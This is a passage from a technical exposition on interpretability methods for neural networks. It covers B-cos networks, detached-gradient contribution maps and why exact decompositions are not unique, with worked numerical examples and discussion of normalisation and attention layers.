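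They concluded that the maps need alignment as well as dynamic linearity. The evidence is confounded, because an ordinary ResNet has biases, which its maps leave out. Comparing only bias-free networks would separate the two explanations, and their next design made that comparison possible.

### The B-cos transform

A CoDA unit computes a new direction for every input. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, fixed the direction after training and let only the length of the weight vector depend on the input. Their unit is a small change to the ordinary linear unit, which computes

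wᵀx = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

The first change is to divide w by its own length. This gives a vector ŵ of length 1, and the output becomes ‖x‖ cos θ. The second change is to raise the size of the cosine to a power B while keeping its sign:

B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ × |cos θ|ᴮ × sign(cos θ)

We can split |cos θ|ᴮ into |cos θ| × |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹. The sign times |cos θ| is simply cos θ, and ‖x‖ cos θ is the linear output ŵᵀx. Therefore

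B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx × |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹

The unit computes a linear output and then shrinks it by a factor between 0 and 1. This makes it dynamic-linear, with the weight vector w(x) = |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹ŵ. The designer chooses B before training.

With B = 1, the factor is always 1, so the unit is linear. For any B of at least 1, the output is at most ‖x‖, which it reaches only when the input points exactly along ŵ. Larger values of B weaken the response to every other direction. The table gives the output as a fraction of ‖x‖.

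| Angle between weights and input | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Böhle and colleagues aimed to make the weights interpretable. They note that an earlier paper on "decoupled networks" had tried an equivalent of B = 2 to improve performance.

In a full layer, each row of the weight matrix gets its own shrinking factor. The layer's matrix is D(x)Ŵ, where the rows of Ŵ have length 1 and D(x) is a diagonal matrix of the factors. A bias-free ReLU layer has the same form, except that its diagonal entries are all 0 or 1, while those of a B-cos layer can also lie in between. In a convolutional layer, x is the patch under the filter, so the factor also varies from one position to the next.

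A small two-layer network with B = 2 and input x = (10, 10) shows how the matrices combine. The first layer has two units, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has a linear output of 10 and a cosine of 0.707, so each returns 7.07. The second layer has one unit with weights (0.6, 0.8). Its linear output is 9.90 and its cosine is 0.99, so it returns 9.8. W(x) is the second-layer unit's weights multiplied by the two cosines, 0.99 and 0.707. Their product is 0.7, so W(x) is (0.42, 0.56). Multiplying each entry by its input gives contributions of 4.2 and 5.6, which sum to the output of 9.8.

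When B is greater than 1, the shrinking factor makes each layer nonlinear, so the network doesn't need ReLUs. But without ReLUs, a stack of layers with B = 1 would reduce to one fixed matrix and could not be compared fairly with networks that use a larger B. Böhle and colleagues therefore also built networks with MaxOut units, each of which contains two B-cos units with separate weights and passes on the larger output. The sum stays exact because the unit with the larger output supplies the row of the matrix. A large output still requires at least one of the two weight vectors to align well with the input. With B = 1, a MaxOut network is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network.

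ReLUs would also have kept the sum exact, but *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks without normalisation layers were much easier to train with MaxOut. The paper attributes the difference to ReLU units that get stuck at zero and stop learning.

### How training creates pressure towards alignment

Whether ŵ resembles an object depends on the loss, the quantity that training reduces, and not on the formula. Böhle and colleagues use binary cross-entropy, which treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question. A sigmoid function σ turns each class's score z into a probability. The loss is −log σ(z) for the correct class and −log(1 − σ(z)) for each of the others.

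The probabilities don't have to sum to 1. In the supplement to the 2022 paper, Böhle and colleagues show a photograph for which a network assigned a probability of 94.08 percent to "bunting" and 97.6 percent to "goldfinch".

The correct class's term in the loss falls whenever its logit rises, however high that logit already is, so training always pushes it upward. The more common softmax loss depends only on the differences between logits. A network can therefore reduce it by lowering the other classes' logits while the correct one stays small.

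An ordinary network can raise a logit by lengthening its weight vectors. In a B-cos network, every weight vector has length 1, so no unit's output can exceed the length of its input. The logit therefore has an upper limit that training can't change. To bring the logit closer to that limit, training has to align the weights of the units that feed it more closely with their inputs. A larger B further reduces the output of poorly aligned units, which weakens the signal to every later layer.

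A unit can't align with every input at once, so it gains most by matching what the images of a class have in common. The loss also penalises high logits for the wrong classes, so a pattern that appears equally often in all classes is of little use. The loss therefore favours patterns that are frequent in one class and rare in the others.

The loss creates this pressure only while it still changes noticeably with the logit. For the correct class, the slope of the loss has magnitude 0.5 at a logit of 0 but only 0.007 at a logit of 5. A network with large logits could therefore stop improving before its weights were well aligned. To prevent this, Böhle and colleagues divide the logits by a constant T before applying the sigmoid. With a larger T, the network needs a larger output before the division, and so better alignment, to reach the same confidence.

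Raising T from 10 to 1,000 in CoDA networks improved localisation but lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.6 to 93.2 percent. Because the network's whole computation is available as a matrix, W(x), training can penalise its large entries directly. This also sharpened the maps, but it required two extra passes per training step, and strong penalties made the predictions more brittle when pixels were removed.

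The loss also falls as the logits for the wrong classes become more negative, which a network could achieve with weights that point away from the input. To encourage positive evidence for the correct class instead, Böhle and colleagues add the same constant to every logit, for all images and classes. With ten classes the constant is −2.2, so a logit of zero gives a probability of 0.1. A wrong class then contributes only 0.11 to the loss, while the correct class contributes 2.3, so raising the correct logit can reduce the loss much more than lowering a wrong one. The network adds the constant after computing the logit, so the contributions still sum exactly to the logit.

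### Why the rows of W(x) can look like the object

The weights of a linear classifier need not look like the class they detect, because they must also cancel out whatever else is in the image, which can completely change their direction. Böhle and colleagues illustrate this with two classification problems in the plane that have the same cluster of red points but a different location for the other class. With B = 1, the best weight vector depends on the boundary between the classes, so it differs between the two problems. With a large B, it points at the red cluster in both. The 2023 paper calls such weights "angular prototypes" because the unit responds to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights.

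In a deep network, every row of W(x) is a combination of first-layer filters, because W₁(x) is the last matrix in the product. The shrinking factors reduce the contribution of filters that don't match the patch beneath them. The remaining filters match it well, so if the later layers give them positive weight, the row reproduces the image's colours and edges at those positions. Where the later layers detect nothing relevant to the class, the row stays close to zero. The row can therefore look like a cut-out of the object, although the method never masks or copies the image.

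For some pictures of gondolas and golf carts, the weights in the row matched the background as well as the object. This is not an error in the attribution if the network used the background to recognise the class, and training did not require it to use only the object.

### The detached backward pass

Nobody needs to write out W(x) in full to explain one class, because a single backward pass gives the row for that class. The ordinary derivative won't do, however. It would also include the effect of a small change in the input on the cosines, and would generally give different numbers. The remedy is to treat the shrinking factors as constants:

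1. Run the network on the image. In every B-cos unit, compute the factor |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹ as usual, then mark it as a constant. Programmers call this detaching it.
2. Run a backward pass from the chosen logit. With the factor fixed, the derivative of each unit's output is the factor times ŵ, which is exactly w(x). Moving back through the layers multiplies their matrices together, so the pass arrives at the input with one row of W(x).
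3. Multiply each entry of the row by the matching input value.
4. At each pixel, add up the products for all colour channels. This gives the contribution map.

In the two-unit example above, the detached pass returns (0.42, 0.56). For MaxOut units, the backward pass automatically follows the unit with the largest output. ReLU networks don't need detaching, because their ordinary gradient is already W(x). For CoDA networks, the longer CoDA paper notes that the matrices to hold constant are the ones the units compute from their inputs.

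Training still uses ordinary derivatives. Only the explanation needs detached ones, so the published B-cos code includes a separate explanation mode. Anyone can check an explanation by summing the whole map, because the total should equal the logit apart from rounding.

Subtracting one class's map from another's shows why the network preferred one class to the other, since the differences sum to the gap between the two logits. The backward pass can also start from a hidden unit. In a B-cos version of DenseNet-121, a 121-layer image classifier, Böhle and colleagues found units in layer 87 that responded to wheels, faces or eyes. Several others responded to watermarks. The 500 images that most strongly activated one of these came from only a fraction of the classes, so the watermarks were a useful but undesirable clue to the class.

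### From weights to a colour picture

The best-known images from B-cos networks show the weights in colour rather than the contributions. These images depend on an input encoding that stores six values per pixel: red, green and blue, and how far each is below its maximum. Alignment makes the weights at a pixel point in a similar direction to these six values, and that direction is enough to recover a colour.

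To make the picture, Böhle and colleagues keep only the pixels whose total contribution is positive, then rescale each pair of weights to sum to 1. For example, if the weights for red and "not red" are 0.03 and 0.01, they become 0.75 and 0.25, and the picture shows red at 75 percent. Each pixel's opacity is proportional to the length of its weight vector, up to the 99.5th percentile of lengths, at and above which pixels are fully opaque.

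These steps remove negative contributions and make the opacity depend only on the size of the weights, not on the products of weights and inputs. The numbers in the colour picture therefore don't sum to the logit, and the contribution map is needed to see how much a region added or subtracted.

### The sweep over B

To measure the effect of alignment, Böhle and colleagues trained networks with different values of B on CIFAR-10. Each network had nine convolutional layers with MaxOut units, followed by a pooling step, and used no normalisation layers.

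| B | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.5 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 |

Accuracy was highest at B = 1.25 and fell by 1.4 percentage points by B = 2.5. With 10,000 test images, each score has a sampling error of about a quarter of a point, so the small differences between B = 1 and B = 1.75 could be due to chance, but the fall by B = 2.5 is larger than that error would explain. A network with B = 2 and single units instead of MaxOut pairs reached 91.5 percent, slightly above a ResNet-20's 91.2 percent.

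By contrast, networks with a higher B localised significantly better on the grid test, and their weights looked more like the objects. The rows of W(x) for a horse or a car were hard to recognise at B = 1 but showed much of the animal or vehicle at B = 2.5.

This comparison is cleaner than any the hybrid ResNets allowed. None of these networks has biases in its layers, so the contributions sum to the logit at every value of B, including B = 1. The improvement in localisation therefore can't come from a more exact sum.

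Networks with different values of B also used different scaling constants. At higher values of B, the signal faded from layer to layer until the outputs reached zero and training stalled. A first-layer filter in these networks takes in 54 numbers, and a random direction in 54 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.14 with the input, so an untrained unit with B = 2 returns only about 2 percent of its input's length. To compensate, Böhle and colleagues multiplied every layer's output by one constant and divided the final output by another. These fixed constants don't affect the exactness of the sum, but the final divisor is the same T that changed alignment in CoDA networks. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the constants rather than the exponent.

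### Exact sums with unhelpful maps

Alignment can also fail in a B-cos network while the sum remains exact. In the 2023 paper, Böhle and colleagues describe a B-cos ResNet-18 whose maps highlighted the edges of every image they examined. The network had no bias parameters, but it had learned to use the image border as a substitute, since every image has a border. The border added a large positive amount to all the class logits. Features of the object then lowered the logits of the wrong classes.

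The maps represented this correctly, and their entries still summed to the logits, but they gave little help in finding the evidence the network had used to identify the object. When Böhle and colleagues subtracted the average map over all classes, the shared contribution from the border cancelled, and the remaining map highlighted the object.

They traced the behaviour to the loss, which rewards very negative logits in every class but one. This reward for negative evidence is much larger with 1,000 classes than with ten. They changed the training target for the wrong classes from 0 to 1/C, where C is the number of classes, and set the fixed constant so that a logit of zero gives that probability. The loss for a wrong class is then lowest at a logit of zero instead of at a very negative one. After retraining, the maps focused on the objects. The change did not affect the matrix products that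 make the sum exact.

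## Why one output can have several exact decompositions

The detached backward pass gives contributions that sum exactly to a B-cos network's logit. Multiplying the input by the network's ordinary gradient can also give scores that sum exactly to that logit, but the two sets of scores usually differ. Their sums therefore give no reason to trust one set over the other.

### A B-cos unit is also homogeneous

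A B-cos unit multiplies its linear output ŵᵀx by the factor |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹. Doubling the input doubles ŵᵀx but doesn't change the angle between weights and input, so the output doubles too. For any positive α,

B-cos(αx; w) = ŵᵀ(αx) × |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹ = α × B-cos(x; w)

The unit is therefore homogeneous of degree 1, and a stack of such units is too, with or without MaxOut, as long as no other layer breaks the scaling rule. Hesse and colleagues build their X-DNNs from piecewise linear activations, but their proof relies only on the scaling rule, so it also covers these B-cos networks. In them, Gradient × Input with the ordinary gradient equals IG from a baseline of zeros, and its scores sum to the logit.

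### One unit worked out in full

We can see how Gradient × Input differs from the contribution map in a single unit with B = 2, weights ŵ = (1, 0) and input x = (3, 4). The input has length 5 and the linear output is 3, so the cosine is 0.6 and the unit returns 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. For positive x₁, the unit's formula is F = x₁²/r, where r is the length of the input.

The detached pass treats the 0.6 as a constant. The row of weights is then (0.6, 0), and the contribution map is (1.8, 0).

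The ordinary gradient also differentiates r:

∂F/∂x₁ = 2x₁/r − x₁³/r³ = 1.2 − 0.216 = 0.984

∂F/∂x₂ = −x₁²x₂/r³ = −0.288

Multiplying by 3 and 4 gives scores of 2.952 and −1.152, which again sum to 1.8. Since the unit has degree 1, these are also its IG scores.

To compute the Shapley values, we need the output for every combination of features present or set to zero. The output is 0 for (0, 0), 3 for (3, 0), 0 for (0, 4) and 1.8 for (3, 4). Adding x₁ raises the output by 3 if x₂ is absent and by 1.8 if x₂ is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.4. Adding x₂ changes nothing if x₁ is absent and lowers the output by 1.2 if x₁ is present, so its Shapley value is −0.6.

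| | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution map | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Gradient × Input, and IG from zero | 2.952 | −1.152 | 1.8 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 |

Deleting x₂ raises the output from 1.8 to 3, yet the contribution map gives x₂ a score of zero. That score is correct because the weight on x₂ is zero, so x₂ adds nothing to the weighted sum. But x₂ also turns the input away from the weights, which lowers the factor from 1 to 0.6, and the map is computed with that factor held fixed. The map therefore doesn't predict the effect of deleting x₂.

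### Why the sum can't settle the matter

The general reason is short. Suppose that a network computes W(x)x, and let M be any matrix that sends this particular x to zero, so that Mx = 0. Then

(W(x) + M)x = W(x)x

The new matrix gives the same output but different contributions. In the two-feature unit, M can add any multiple of (4, −3) to the row, because its product with the input (3, 4) is 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0. Every row of the form (0.6 + 4t, −3t) therefore gives the output 1.8. Setting t = 0 gives the contribution map, t = 0.05 gives the Shapley values and t = 0.096 gives the ordinary gradient.

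With more features, the row can change in more independent directions while the scores still sum to the logit. A 224 × 224 image with six values per pixel has 301,056 features. The requirement on the sum is a single equation, so it leaves 301,055 such directions.

Any function can take this form. For any nonzero input x, multiplying the row F(x)x/‖x‖² by x gives F(x), because the dot product of x with itself is ‖x‖². The resulting scores divide the output among the features in proportion to their squared values. Even if a network ignores its input and always returns 5, the scores for an image would sum to exactly 5, with the brightest pixels getting the largest scores.

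Taking the factors from the network's own computation rules out most of these rows, but not all, because the same computation can often be written in more than one way. The B-cos formula, for example, has two equal forms, ŵᵀx × |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹ and ‖x‖ × |cos θ|ᴮ × sign(cos θ). Holding the cosine constant in the first form gives the row (0.6, 0), as above. Doing the same in the second leaves 0.36‖x‖, whose gradient is 0.36x/‖x‖ = (0.216, 0.288). The contributions become 0.648 and 1.152, so most of the credit moves to x₂, even though its weight is zero.

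Böhle and colleagues use the form with ŵᵀx for a good reason: its rows are scaled copies of the trained weights, whereas the rows of the other form are scaled copies of the input. But both decompositions are exact, so exactness alone is not a reason to prefer either one.

### When the detached row is the true gradient

The product rule shows what detaching leaves out. For an output w₁(x)x₁ + … + wₙ(x)xₙ,

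∂F/∂xⱼ = wⱼ(x) + Σᵢ xᵢ ∂wᵢ/∂xⱼ

The detached pass returns only wⱼ(x). The sum over i describes how the weights themselves respond to feature j.

In a ReLU network without biases, W(x) is constant within each linear piece, so the sum over i is zero. The detached map, ordinary Gradient × Input and IG from zero then give the same attributions. The same holds for a B-cos network with MaxOut units and B = 1. Comparing these three methods on a bias-free ReLU network therefore doesn't reveal the ambiguity. Shapley values can still differ from these attributions, as they did for min(x₁, x₂).

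For a B-cos unit with a larger B, subtracting the detached row from the gradient gives

∇F − w(x) = (B − 1) |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹ (ŵ − cos θ · x/‖x‖)

The vector in the last pair of brackets is the part of ŵ perpendicular to the input. Its dot product with x is zero, so it moves credit between features without changing the total. In the worked example, this vector is (0.64, −0.48). Multiplying it by 0.6 gives (0.384, −0.288), and adding the detached row (0.6, 0) gives the gradient (0.984, −0.288).

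The gap is zero if B = 1 or if the weights point exactly along the input. Its size relative to the length of w(x) is (B − 1) sin θ. With B = 2, that is 0.98 at an angle of 80°, 0.8 in the worked example and 0.17 at 10°, so the gap is smaller for a well-aligned unit. The formula covers only one unit, and differences from many layers combine in a deep network, so the gap in a trained model has to be measured.

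The detached row reproduces the output at the input where we computed it, but it isn't a first-order approximation to the output nearby. If x₂ falls from 4 to 3, the unit's output rises from 1.8 to 2.12. The true gradient predicts 2.09, but the detached row still predicts 1.8 because its weight on x₂ is zero.

### Freezing in relevance propagation

Detaching, or freezing, is also a common way to explain transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Their layers don't have degree 1, so ordinary Gradient × Input doesn't sum to the output. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) traced this failure to layer normalisation and attention.

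Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the input doubles both the numerator and the divisor, so the output stays the same. The function is therefore homogeneous of degree 0, and by Euler's theorem with k = 0, the Gradient × Input scores sum to zero, whatever the output is. In practice, layers add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so the scores sum to a small fraction of the output instead. Ali and colleagues derived this fraction as ε/(ε + variance), which is about one part in 100,000 when the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001.

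An attention layer computes weighted averages of token vectors, where a token is a word or part of a word. To get the weights, it scores how well each token matches the one it is working on, then applies a softmax so that the weights sum to 1. A token affects the result through both its vector and its effect on the weights. The ordinary gradient counts both effects, so the attributions computed from it need not add up to the output. Under the simplifying assumption that match scores and token vectors both average to zero, Ali and colleagues showed that the difference depends on the covariance between them. That covariance is unlikely to be zero, because the layer computes the match scores from the same token vectors.

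They propose treating the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants when computing an explanation. Each of the two layers is then linear and passes on exactly the total it receives, as relevance propagation, the family of methods that includes ε-LRP, requires of every layer. In code, this needs only a few detach instructions followed by standard Gradient × Input, and it takes no longer than the ordinary version. Earlier work on LSTMs, an older kind of language network, had held gates constant in the same way.

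The drawback is the same as in the B-cos unit. Ali and colleagues note that the tokens used to form the queries, which determine where the layer attends, receive no relevance through the attention weights. For example, if a pronoun makes a model attend to an earlier name, the name gets credit for the information it supplied, but the pronoun gets none for directing attention there.

### A whole language model as one set of matrices

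Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied the idea to complete language models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2, without retraining them. These models have few or no bias terms. Golden froze the normalisation divisors, the attention weights and the gates, which are input-dependent multipliers in the layers between attention steps. The remaining computation is linear in the token embeddings.

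The usual detached pass recovers one row of W(x). Golden computed all the rows, which together are called the detached Jacobian. It has one matrix for each input token, and for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives the output embedding, the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Computing the Jacobian for eight input tokens took about 10 seconds on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

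The relative error was near 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit arithmetic and near 10⁻³ with 16-bit arithmetic. In the journal version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), Golden used 64-bit arithmetic and reduced the error to below 10⁻¹³. The ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reproducing the output.

The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, as expected from an algebraic identity with some rounding. The match shows that Golden froze the right terms and left out no significant constant. It can't show that these matrices are the right explanation, since other matrices would match equally well.

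In Llama 3, a SwiGLU layer multiplies two signals computed from the same input. One of them passes through Swish, an activation that multiplies a number z by sigmoid(z). Golden froze the Swish signal and treated the layer as linear in the other signal. Suppose the Swish signal depends only on a feature with the value 2, and the other signal only on a feature with the value 3. The output is Swish(2) × 3 = 5.28, and Golden's choice attributes all of it to the second feature. Freezing the second signal and the sigmoid inside Swish would instead attribute all of it to the first feature, which is also exact. Ordinary Gradient × Input credits both features, and its attributions add up to about 11.8, more than twice the output.

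### Freezing doesn't need homogeneity

Golden uses the word "homogeneous" loosely when explaining why the method works. The first version describes gated activations such as Swish as homogeneous functions of order 1, but Swish, like GELU, fails the scaling rule, since Swish(2) is 1.76, more than twice Swish(1), which is 0.73. The journal version correctly says that a transformer is not homogeneous of order 1, but it still describes freezing as a way to make the model "adaptively homogeneous".

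That description is only trivially true, because holding all the multipliers constant makes the function linear, and every linear function is homogeneous of degree 1. Freezing requires only that each layer of the original network multiply its input by something and add no constant. Homogeneity is a condition on how the original network responds to scaling, and it makes the *ordinary* gradient complete. Swish can be frozen but is not homogeneous. A B-cos unit meets both conditions, so its frozen gradient and its ordinary gradient are both complete.

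Golden notes that the matrices reproduce the output only for the input sequence that produced them, and that the correct matrices are very different even a short distance away in embedding space. In a bias-free ReLU network, by contrast, one matrix is valid throughout a linear piece. The journal version therefore replaces "locally linear" with "pointwise linear". Golden argues that the restriction matters less for language models, because real inputs are sequences of tokens and never fall between two embeddings. This is a fair point about small changes, but people also want to know what would happen if one word were different, and answering that requires a new set of matrices.

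The ambiguity matters more for Golden's interpretation of the matrices. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main directions correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "most". The matrices are also close to rank 1, so most of their effect is along a single direction. Reproducing the output can't establish either finding. If yᵢ is what token i contributes to the output embedding, the matrix yᵢxᵢᵀ/‖xᵢ‖² gives the same contribution and has rank 1 for any model.

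Golden therefore offers separate evidence by using a matrix computed at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" to steer the model on other prompts. When Golden mixed the matrix's output into the processing of "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 went on to describe the Golden Gate Bridge. This is a better test because it applies the matrix to an input other than the one it was computed for, where different exact matrices give different outputs. But Golden calls the results a pilot and shows three examples. Repeating the test with a different exact matrix would show how much the steering depends on the choice of what to freeze.

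### Stability as a way to choose

The weakness of the form W(x)x was known before B-cos networks. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) considered models of the form f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, where a neural network computes the coefficients θ(x). They observed that such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network without further constraints. The coefficients should behave like those of a linear model, at least near the input.

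Their stability condition limits how fast the coefficients may change. In the general form of their model, θ multiplies a short list of concepts h(x), which can be the raw features or something learned, such as types of pen stroke. The condition requires that around every input x₀ there is a neighbourhood and a constant L such that

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

for every x in the neighbourhood. The constant may differ from one input to another, so the condition is mild. With raw features as the concepts, it doesn't select a single answer in the worked example. All the rows we found for the input (3, 4) vary smoothly around it, so all of them pass.

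The penalty that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add to the training loss is stricter. For raw features it is

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

with a multiplier that trades accuracy against stability. The penalty pushes the coefficients towards the true gradient, and if it reaches zero, the detached row and the gradient are identical. For the B-cos unit at (3, 4), it would be 0.48.

This penalty resolves the ambiguity by making the contribution map and Gradient × Input agree. If the penalty is zero at every input, then f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx = ∇f(x)ᵀx, which is Euler's identity for degree 1. By the converse of Euler's theorem, the model must then be homogeneous of degree 1. A self-explaining network that meets this condition, with raw features and no offset, is therefore an X-DNN.

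A bias-free ReLU network has zero penalty wherever its gradient exists, without any special training. But its coefficients can jump at the borders between linear pieces, which violates the stability condition there. Two almost identical images on opposite sides of a border could get very different maps, each equal to the true gradient. A low penalty ensures that the coefficients predict the effect of small changes, but it doesn't by itself ensure that similar inputs have similar explanations.

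### Alignment as a way to choose

Böhle and colleagues group their networks with self-explaining networks and ReLU networks because all of them compute an input-dependent linear map, W(x). Their networks add alignment and don't require W(x) to match the gradient.

For a single unit, this does reduce the ambiguity. A B-cos unit's weight vector has length at most 1. Among such vectors, only x/‖x‖ gives the maximum output ‖x‖, so a unit at its maximum has just one possible row. At 95 percent of the maximum, the part of the row at right angles to the input has length at most 0.31. In the worked example, where the output is 36 percent of the maximum, the limit is 0.93, which excludes very little.

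Changing the weights in that example to (0.6, 0.8) aligns them perfectly with the input (3, 4), and the output rises to 5. The contribution map, Gradient × Input and IG now all give (1.8, 3.2), while the Shapley values are (1.76, 3.24). The methods that disagreed about the sign of x₂'s contribution now differ by only 0.04. However, deleting x₁ lowers the output by 2.44, which is more than the 1.8 that the contribution map assigns to it.

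A network can't keep all its units at this maximum, because they have to respond differently to different classes. The limits for one unit also don't apply directly to a row of W(x), which combines many units across many layers. Alignment therefore makes the exact decompositions more similar but not equal.

A row's resemblance to the input is not in itself evidence that the row explains how the network works. The row F(x)x/‖x‖² is a scaled copy of the input for every network, including one that always returns 5. A B-cos row is more informative because the network builds it from trained filters, which are the same for every image and could have failed to match this one.

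## Normalisation, attention and input encoding: where constant terms return

A contribution map sums to the logit only if no layer adds a constant. Plain stacks of B-cos units or bias-free ReLU layers meet this condition, but modern image networks also contain normalisation layers and positional embeddings, whose standard forms add constants. Even a network with no bias parameters can compute a constant from its input.

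### What normalisation layers add

A normalisation layer keeps signals in a steady range, which makes training easier. It computes

γ × (x − mean)/√variance + β

where γ and β are learned numbers. The offset β is an ordinary bias. The mean can act as a second bias, depending on where it comes from.

During training, batch normalisation computes a mean and variance for each channel over many images. After training, it uses stored running averages, so both numbers are constants. Suppose the stored mean is 3, the stored standard deviation is 2, the scale γ is 1 and the shift β is 0.5. The layer turns an input of 7 into 2.5. Multiplying the input by its weight of 1/2 gives 3.5, and the remaining −1 is a constant, made up of −1.5 from the stored mean and 0.5 from β.

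Layer normalisation subtracts the input's own mean. For the values 2, 4 and 9, the mean is 5 and the centred values are −3, −1 and 4. This subtraction is a matrix multiplication: each output is two thirds of the corresponding input minus one third of each of the other two. An input of zeros stays at zero, whereas subtracting a stored mean of 5 would turn each zero into −5. The only constant term in layer normalisation is therefore β.

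Böhle and colleagues removed batch normalisation from their original B-cos networks. In *B-cos Alignment*, they restored normalisation in a bias-free form, which Mohan and colleagues had used for denoisers. *B-cos Alignment* deletes β from every normalisation layer and also deletes the stored mean from batch normalisation. Each layer then only multiplies its input by γ/√variance, except that layer normalisation centres the input first. The detached backward pass treats this multiplier as a constant, as it does the shrinking factors of B-cos units.

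This repair restores the exact sum, but it weakens part of the argument for alignment, which relied on weight vectors of length 1 to prevent a unit from raising its output with longer weights. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), whose *B-cosification* method converts trained networks into B-cos networks, point out that a batch normalisation layer after a B-cos layer cancels the length of the weights anyway, because doubling the weights doubles both the output and its standard deviation. They therefore leave the weights at their original lengths, and the maps still locate objects well. In such networks the pressure towards alignment presumably comes from the factor |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹, which does not depend on the weights' length.

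### Dividing by the input's own size

Batch normalisation divides by a stored number after training, so its bias-free version is then homogeneous of degree 1. Layer normalisation, used in the transformers that Ali and colleagues studied, divides by a number computed from the current input, so it has degree 0. For example, the function F(a, b) = a/√(a² + b²), which divides a by the length of the input, gives 3/5 = 0.6 at (3, 4) and 6/10 = 0.6 at (6, 8).

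The detached pass holds the length at 5. Its weights are (0.2, 0), and the contributions are 0.6 and 0. The ordinary gradient includes the effect of each feature on the length:

∂F/∂a = b²/‖x‖³ = 16/125 = 0.128

∂F/∂b = −ab/‖x‖³ = −12/125 = −0.096

| | Score for a | Score for b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detached pass | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |

The Gradient × Input scores sum to zero, as Euler's theorem implies for a function that is homogeneous of degree 0. Their signs show that raising a increases the output and raising b lowers it, but the scores don't divide the 0.6 between the features.

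IG from zero doesn't help here, because the function has no value at zero. If the path starts at 1 percent of the input, the IG scores are the Gradient × Input scores multiplied by ln 100, or 1.77 and −1.77. They grow without limit as the starting point approaches zero, but their sum stays zero.

The small constant ε in real layers avoids the division by zero. If we add ε = 0.00001 to the squared length in the example, the output at zero becomes 0 and the IG attributions sum to about 0.6. But more than two thirds of the rise in output happens in the first 0.06 percent of the line, so an estimate from a few hundred evenly spaced points would miss most of it.

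A B-cos network with layer normalisation can therefore have exact contribution maps without being an X-DNN. Its detached map sums to the logit, while its ordinary Gradient × Input scores generally do not.

### How much the omitted constants matter

To measure the effect of leaving the constants in, Böhle and colleagues trained B-cos versions of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of normalisation layer. For each test image, they calculated how much of the gap between the two highest logits came from the bias term b(x). For example, if the logits are 5 and 3 and the bias terms differ by 1.5 in favour of the higher-scoring class, the bias accounts for 75 percent of the gap. The difference between the two classes' contribution maps explains only the other 25 percent.

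With batch normalisation and instance normalisation (which normalises each channel of each image separately), the bias accounted for most of the gap, so a map without the bias omits most of the reason for choosing one class over the other. With layer normalisation, the bias did not seem decisive. With position normalisation, which normalises the channels at each image position, the bias tended to favour the second class, so the pixels contributed more than the whole gap. Böhle and colleagues therefore used only bias-free normalisation in their ImageNet networks.

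Arya and colleagues tested whether biases also change where the contributions fall. They fine-tuned converted networks with and without biases and scored the contribution maps on the 3 × 3 grid test, where an evenly spread map scores about 11 percent.

| Localisation score | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 46.8% | 87.4% |
| ResNet-50, original weights | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 88.5% | 91.7% |
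| DenseNet-121 | 86.9% | 91.2% |

These results come from single runs, but repeated runs of ResNet-18 varied by only about half a point. Classification accuracy differed by at most 0.2 points between the two columns. Restoring only mean subtraction in a bias-free ResNet-18's batch normalisation lowered its localisation score from 86.8 to 28.8 percent.

In the row for the ResNet-50 with the original weights, the maps were incomplete when the network had biases, yet they located the objects as well as the complete maps did. The grid test therefore can't be used to tell whether a map leaves something out. The only reliable check is to compare the map's sum with the logit.

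### Attention

In vision transformers, the tokens represent image patches. Let the tokens be the columns of a matrix X, and let Q, K and V be learned matrices. The match scores are then XᵀQᵀKX, and the softmax turns them into the attention matrix A(X), which the layer uses to weight the values VX.

No step adds a constant to the values. Once A(X) is fixed, the layer is linear in the tokens, so the detached pass can include it, as it did in ordinary language models. This linearity also holds when several attention heads run in parallel and a matrix U combines their outputs. In *B-cos Alignment*, Böhle and colleagues replaced only U with a B-cos layer and kept Q, K and V linear, because this gave the best results. Similarly, Arya and colleagues write GELU as z multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z, then hold that number constant, which removes GELU's implicit bias from the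 detached calculation.

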